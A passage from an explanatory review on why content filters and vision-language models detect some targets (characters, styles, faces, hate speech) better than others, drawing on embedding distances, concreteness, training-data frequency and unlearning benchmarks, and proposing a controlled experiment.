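Average distances between embeddings can hide a clue that distinguishes two groups of sentences. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) divided the average distance between two groups of sentences by the average distance within each group. A ratio of 1 means no separation on this measure. For sentences about computer science and Shakespeare, the ratio was 1.41 with one language model and 1.49 with another, BERT. For hateful tweets and other tweets, it was 1.01 with both models.

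Recent text filters recognise hate speech quite well on other test sets, although the last result seems to suggest that language models cannot. A small calculation shows how both results are possible. Each BERT embedding has 1,024 numbers. Suppose they all vary independently and by the same amount, and just one separates hateful tweets from the rest by d′ = 4. A filter using that number would do as well as the mug detector, yet the average distance between tweets from different groups would be less than 1% larger than the average distance between tweets from the same group.

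The choice of harmless examples also matters. All the tweets came from one collection about the 2020 US presidential election, so the hateful and harmless ones shared a subject and a style, whereas the computer science and Shakespeare sentences shared neither. The low ratio for hate may therefore reflect how similar the harmless tweets were to the hateful ones.

### Concrete and abstract concepts

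Concrete things, such as bananas, are easier to photograph than abstract ones, such as accountability. In *Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts*, Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli (2024) tested how far this difference shows up in pictures. They used people's ratings of words to choose about 500 very concrete nouns and 500 very abstract ones, and collected up to 25 pictures of each from Bing. For every picture, they found the 25 most similar pictures in the whole collection and counted how many belonged to the same noun.

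With embeddings from a neural network trained to classify images, the average share was 26.4% for concrete nouns and 2.8% for abstract ones, compared with about 0.1% for random choice. On pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, again with 25 per noun, the shares were 6.7% and 3.7%. Flickr users tag their own photographs, often loosely, which may explain why the gap was much smaller.

The Bing result is consistent with abstract targets such as hate and harassment being difficult to detect. But nearly three quarters of the pictures closest to a concrete noun's picture belonged to other nouns, so concreteness alone does not make a target easy. The measure also does not distinguish variation within a concept from similarity between concepts. A picture of a cup can be closest to pictures of other nouns because cups vary or because mugs look like cups.

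Tater and colleagues identified five common reasons pictures of one noun differ. The word may have several senses, the surroundings may change, or people may picture the idea differently. The word can also refer to something in popular culture, as when a search for "office" finds the television series. Some ideas have no distinctive appearance, so people illustrate "intention", for example, by writing the word in the picture. A filter could find that picture by reading the word, but this would not help with a picture that expressed the same idea without text.

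Thirteen volunteers chose from five reasons to explain the differences between pairs of pictures. Tater and colleagues report high agreement on most pairs, but the overall agreement score was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The five reasons are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a measurement of what causes spread.

### Exposure in training data

Concrete nouns may also be easier to detect because they appear more often in training data. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026), which compared a language model with a related vision-language model, names word frequency as a possible explanation for part of the effect it found.

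The best-known study of frequency is now mainly of historical interest because its models are old. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) examined 4,029 concepts, five collections of training pictures and 34 models, including ten versions of CLIP and 24 image generators. The researchers counted a training example only if both the caption and the picture contained the concept.

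Each tenfold increase in the number of examples raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. If going from 1,000 pictures to 10,000 raised accuracy by ten percentage points, raising it another ten would take 100,000 pictures in total.

A concept that is common in training data may also have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check whether this explained the result, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million most similar pictures from a collection of 200 million. Models trained on the remaining pictures still did better on more frequent concepts.

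The same concepts tended to be rare in all the collections, so if a filter adds a second model trained on another collection, that model may miss the same obscure character as the first. Captions also often failed to match their pictures, which could be a particular problem for fictional settings. A still of Darth Vader in a white corridor probably has a caption about Darth Vader, so a model would learn little from it about what distinguishes the corridor.

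Current models train on far more data, but fame still matters, as it did when Claude Fable 5.2 had to name each story's author.

Later work shows that the frequency of a single concept is only part of exposure. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how often two words appear in the same caption compared with what chance would predict:

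PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, and p is the share of captions containing a word or pair of words. If 1% of captions mention a broom and 2% mention a kitchen, we would expect 0.02% to mention both by chance. If 0.2% do, the pair is ten times as common as expected, and its PMI is log 10. Dividing by the words' separate frequencies removes most of the advantage common words have.

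Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures that combined a familiar object with something else and asked CLIP to identify the object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than for the 5% with the highest. A much larger version of CLIP narrowed the gap by little more than one percentage point.

The image generator may also have drawn unusual pairs less well. Qu and Xie therefore pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs, where the main object was certainly present. The gap was still 10 points. A filter trained on similar data might recognise Mario less reliably in a courtroom than beside a red mushroom, even though he looks the same in both.

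Exposure can also cause false alarms. LLaVA, a VLM built on CLIP, tended to answer "yes" to questions whose concepts often appeared together, even when the correct answer was "no". If Mario often appears in captions with plumbers and red caps, a similar tendency could lead a VLM to report him when an image shows an ordinary plumber in a red cap. More training pictures of Mario could then raise recall without improving precision.

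*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on combinations of objects that it had seen separately in training but never together. The more often the objects had appeared separately, the better CLIP handled the combination. Developers may therefore not need a training picture of every scene in which a character such as Mario could appear.

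Word frequency is a weaker guide for some abstract concepts. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) examined when language models of increasing size learned criteria for judging text. The study sorted the criteria into three groups by their pattern of learning, and average word frequency was almost the same in all three. Models learned compact, procedural ideas, such as how surprise works, earlier than frequency predicted, and learned broad ideas expressed in common words, such as "provide context and continuity", later. But word counts are a crude measure of exposure, because "context" appears in many texts from which a model would not learn how to provide it.

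Exposure during training may also affect how consistently a model responds to a target. Ponde and colleagues found that two image classifiers responded much more consistently to cats, dogs and cars than to microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art. The classifiers had been trained to label only the first three. Rangoli designs may vary more than cats, so the result does not prove that training caused the difference. Still, it suggests that researchers should use more than one model to measure how varied a target is.

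### Scores that mix the generator and the detector

In one study, detectors found characters more often than artists or celebrities, but this may not settle which are easiest to detect. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, tested ways to remove a concept from an image generator. As a baseline, they reported how often detectors found the requested target in pictures from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5. The rates were 84–87% for three characters, 59–70% for three artists and 59–74% for three celebrities.

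These figures are identical to those in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an older study with more targets, so the two studies do not confirm each other. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* covers ten targets in each category and used about 10,000 prompts for each target.

| Category | Three targets | Ten targets, range | Ten targets, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 84–87% | 40–87% | 68% |
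| Artists | 59–70% | 55–78% | 64% |
| Celebrities | 59–74% | 52–74% | 63% |

The newer study happened to use the three characters with the highest scores: Buzz Lightyear, Pikachu and Mickey Mouse. When all ten characters are included, their lead over artists shrinks to about five percentage points. Stitch scored 40%, lower than any of the artists or celebrities.

Even the remaining difference does not measure how easy the targets are to detect, because the detector can find only what the generator has drawn:

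detection rate = share drawn × recall + (1 − share drawn) × false-positive rate

A 64% detection rate for an artist's style could mean that the generator produced the style every time and the detector missed it in 36% of the pictures, or that the generator produced it in 64% of the pictures and the detector made no mistakes. The studies used a VLM to detect characters and styles but a specialised face detector for celebrities, so differences in detection rates between these categories could come from the detectors.

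In the 2024 benchmark, the VLM also received three reference pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated from the same prompt. It was instructed to reject the comparison if none of them clearly showed the target. A generator that draws Stitch badly could therefore lower his score in two ways, by producing a poor test picture and by producing poor references.

The older study's appendix has a better comparison. Moon and colleagues tested two VLMs on already labeled pictures, so the result did not depend on whether Stable Diffusion had followed a prompt. The table gives the VLMs' recall and false-positive rates. Its last two columns are estimates from the two-normal-curve model.

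| VLM and target | Recall | False-positive rate | Approximate d′ | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5, characters | 83.2% | 1.5% | 3.1 | 79% |
| InternVL2.5, styles | 82.5% | 4.7% | 2.6 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, characters | 85.1% | 0.5% | 3.6 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, styles | 76.1% | 9.9% | 2.0 | 37% |

Both VLMs distinguished characters better than styles, and the gap was large for Qwen. Most of InternVL's gap came from false alarms, which recall doesn't measure. The styles were broad movements such as Impressionism, so the styles of individual artists would probably be harder to distinguish. The character test covered only five Disney characters, including Mickey Mouse and Winnie the Pooh, and telling them apart is much easier than telling Mario from a similar plumber.

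InternVL's error rates also suggest that roughly 82% of Stable Diffusion's character pictures and 76% of its style pictures contained the requested target. But the same calculation gives more than 100% for Buzz Lightyear, which is impossible. InternVL must have detected him in generated pictures more reliably than it detected the labelled characters on average, so the estimates for whole categories are uncertain too.

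Spread and exposure also affect the generator. Jeong and Lee noticed that asking for a "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" usually produced the Bavarian castle without a coaster. Photographs of the castle look very similar, while coasters come in many shapes and patterns. To test whether uniform training pictures cause this, they trained copies of Stable Diffusion on five sets of 120 pictures of the castle, ranging from nearly identical to fairly varied, and did the same for Machu Picchu and the Colosseum.

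The building crowded out the other object in the prompt more often when the training pictures were more uniform. This trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of building and generator version, and it also appeared with the Minions and Van Gogh's style. Tests that rely on generated pictures may therefore make targets with uniform training pictures seem easier to detect, because the generator draws them more prominently.

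*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) describes a similar effect of exposure and defines an imitation threshold as the smallest number of training pictures a generator needs to produce a recognisable version of a person or style. Below that number, the outputs contain little for a filter to detect.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The best remedy depends on why the filter fails. None of the five common ones works for every target.

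| Cause of the failure | Remedy | Measured support |
|---|---|---|
| The filter lacks examples of the target | Add references | Strong for copies and faces, limited for styles |
| Harmless outputs resemble the target | Train on near misses | Indirect and mixed |
| The rule is vague | Narrow the definition | Some |
| The answer depends on facts outside the output | Supply context | Little |
| People recognise the target better than software does | Add human review | Depends on the target |

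Adding a hash or face template lets a filter find a file or person it couldn't before. Adding examples helps less when the target is a whole category. Extra training prompts improved Su and colleagues' style detector only for artists in the training set, and a few labelled examples improved Claude 3.5's precision on Mario but barely improved it on Iron Man.

Xu and colleagues proposed training VLMs on near misses but did not test the idea. The closest evidence comes from Qu and Xie, who trained CLIP on photographs with unrelated objects pasted in. On new photographs edited in the same way, the gap between common and rare pairs fell from 10 points to 1. But on their fully generated pictures, this training reduced the effect of rare pairs barely more than training on unedited photographs did. An operator who trains a Superman filter on images of caped heroes from one generator should therefore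 test it on such images from another. Such training can carry over, since the correction for faces wearing makeup also worked on unfamiliar makeup styles and generators.

A clearer definition can help even without retraining. GPT-4V, for example, did better on UnsafeBench when it had definitions of the unsafe categories. Narrowing the rule also makes the task easier, but it can leave harmful content undetected. People can agree on a list of banned hate symbols, and software can learn to recognise them. A filter limited to that list would be more accurate because it had less to find, but it would ignore a caption comparing a family to vermin.

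A detector needs context when the output lacks the information needed to identify a concept. For example, a filter needs the original photograph to judge whether an edit has undressed someone. *CopyJudge* did well on characters when it had the originals for comparison, but it also used several rounds of model judgements, so the benefit of the originals alone is unknown. Context can also mislead, as the location hints in *GeoContext* seem to have done.

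The evidence for human review is strongest for faces, since volunteers told identical twins apart better than software did, although the two were tested on different photographs. Most of the networks beat untrained volunteers at recognizing styles, so a reviewer would need to know the artists. Two reviewers may disagree about whether an output is hateful. Review is also too slow and expensive for every output, so people usually see only what software has already flagged. They can dismiss false alarms but cannot catch violations that the software missed.

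### Varying one property at a time

Pikachu and Monet's style differ in almost every property, so comparing them cannot show which property matters most. An experiment could test this by changing one property of a target while keeping the rest the same.

Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, built a test that partly does this. They generated 36,000 pictures of 100 kinds of object, varying ten attributes at three levels of difficulty. For occlusion, a golden retriever might be fully visible, 30–50% hidden or 70–90% hidden. In 80–90% of cases, most classifiers recognised a harder picture only if they also recognised the easier ones. Deciding each result by coin toss would produce this pattern half the time.

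A similar test for filters could use invented characters that are in no model's training data. Each would have four distinctive parts, such as a striped tail or a square ear. Researchers would draw the characters with 3D software, because an image generator might leave out a part. They would then train copies of an open VLM on captioned pictures of the characters and test each copy on new pictures.

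| Property to vary | Settings |
|---|---|
| Within-class spread | One, five or twenty combinations of colour and clothing |
| Closeness of near misses | Lookalikes share none, one, two or three of the four parts |
| One part that settles it | The part that lookalikes lack is visible or hidden |
| Exposure | 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 training pictures |

The researchers would vary one property at a time and keep the other three at a middle setting. For each setting, they could test 500 pictures of the character and 2,000 near misses. A 1% false-positive rate would produce about 20 false alarms, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. Several people should also check whether they can still recognise the character when a part is hidden.

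Researchers should not measure spread only with the model they are testing, since it may represent familiar targets as more uniform. Jeong and Lee used CLIP to sort their training pictures by similarity, then confirmed the order with another model, DINOv2.

If irrelevant variation does little harm, as the mug example suggests, d′ should hardly change between one outfit and twenty while the deciding part is visible, but fall sharply when that part is hidden. If d′ falls with every new outfit even though the part is visible, irrelevant variation matters more than the example suggests.

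The same design could test styles. The software would render many scenes with one combination of palette, brushwork and lighting, and near misses with only some of these features. The researchers could choose scenes and near misses so that the style matched an invented character in spread, exposure and distance from its lookalikes. If the character still had a higher d′, the most likely reason would be that the character, unlike the style, has a part that is enough to identify it.
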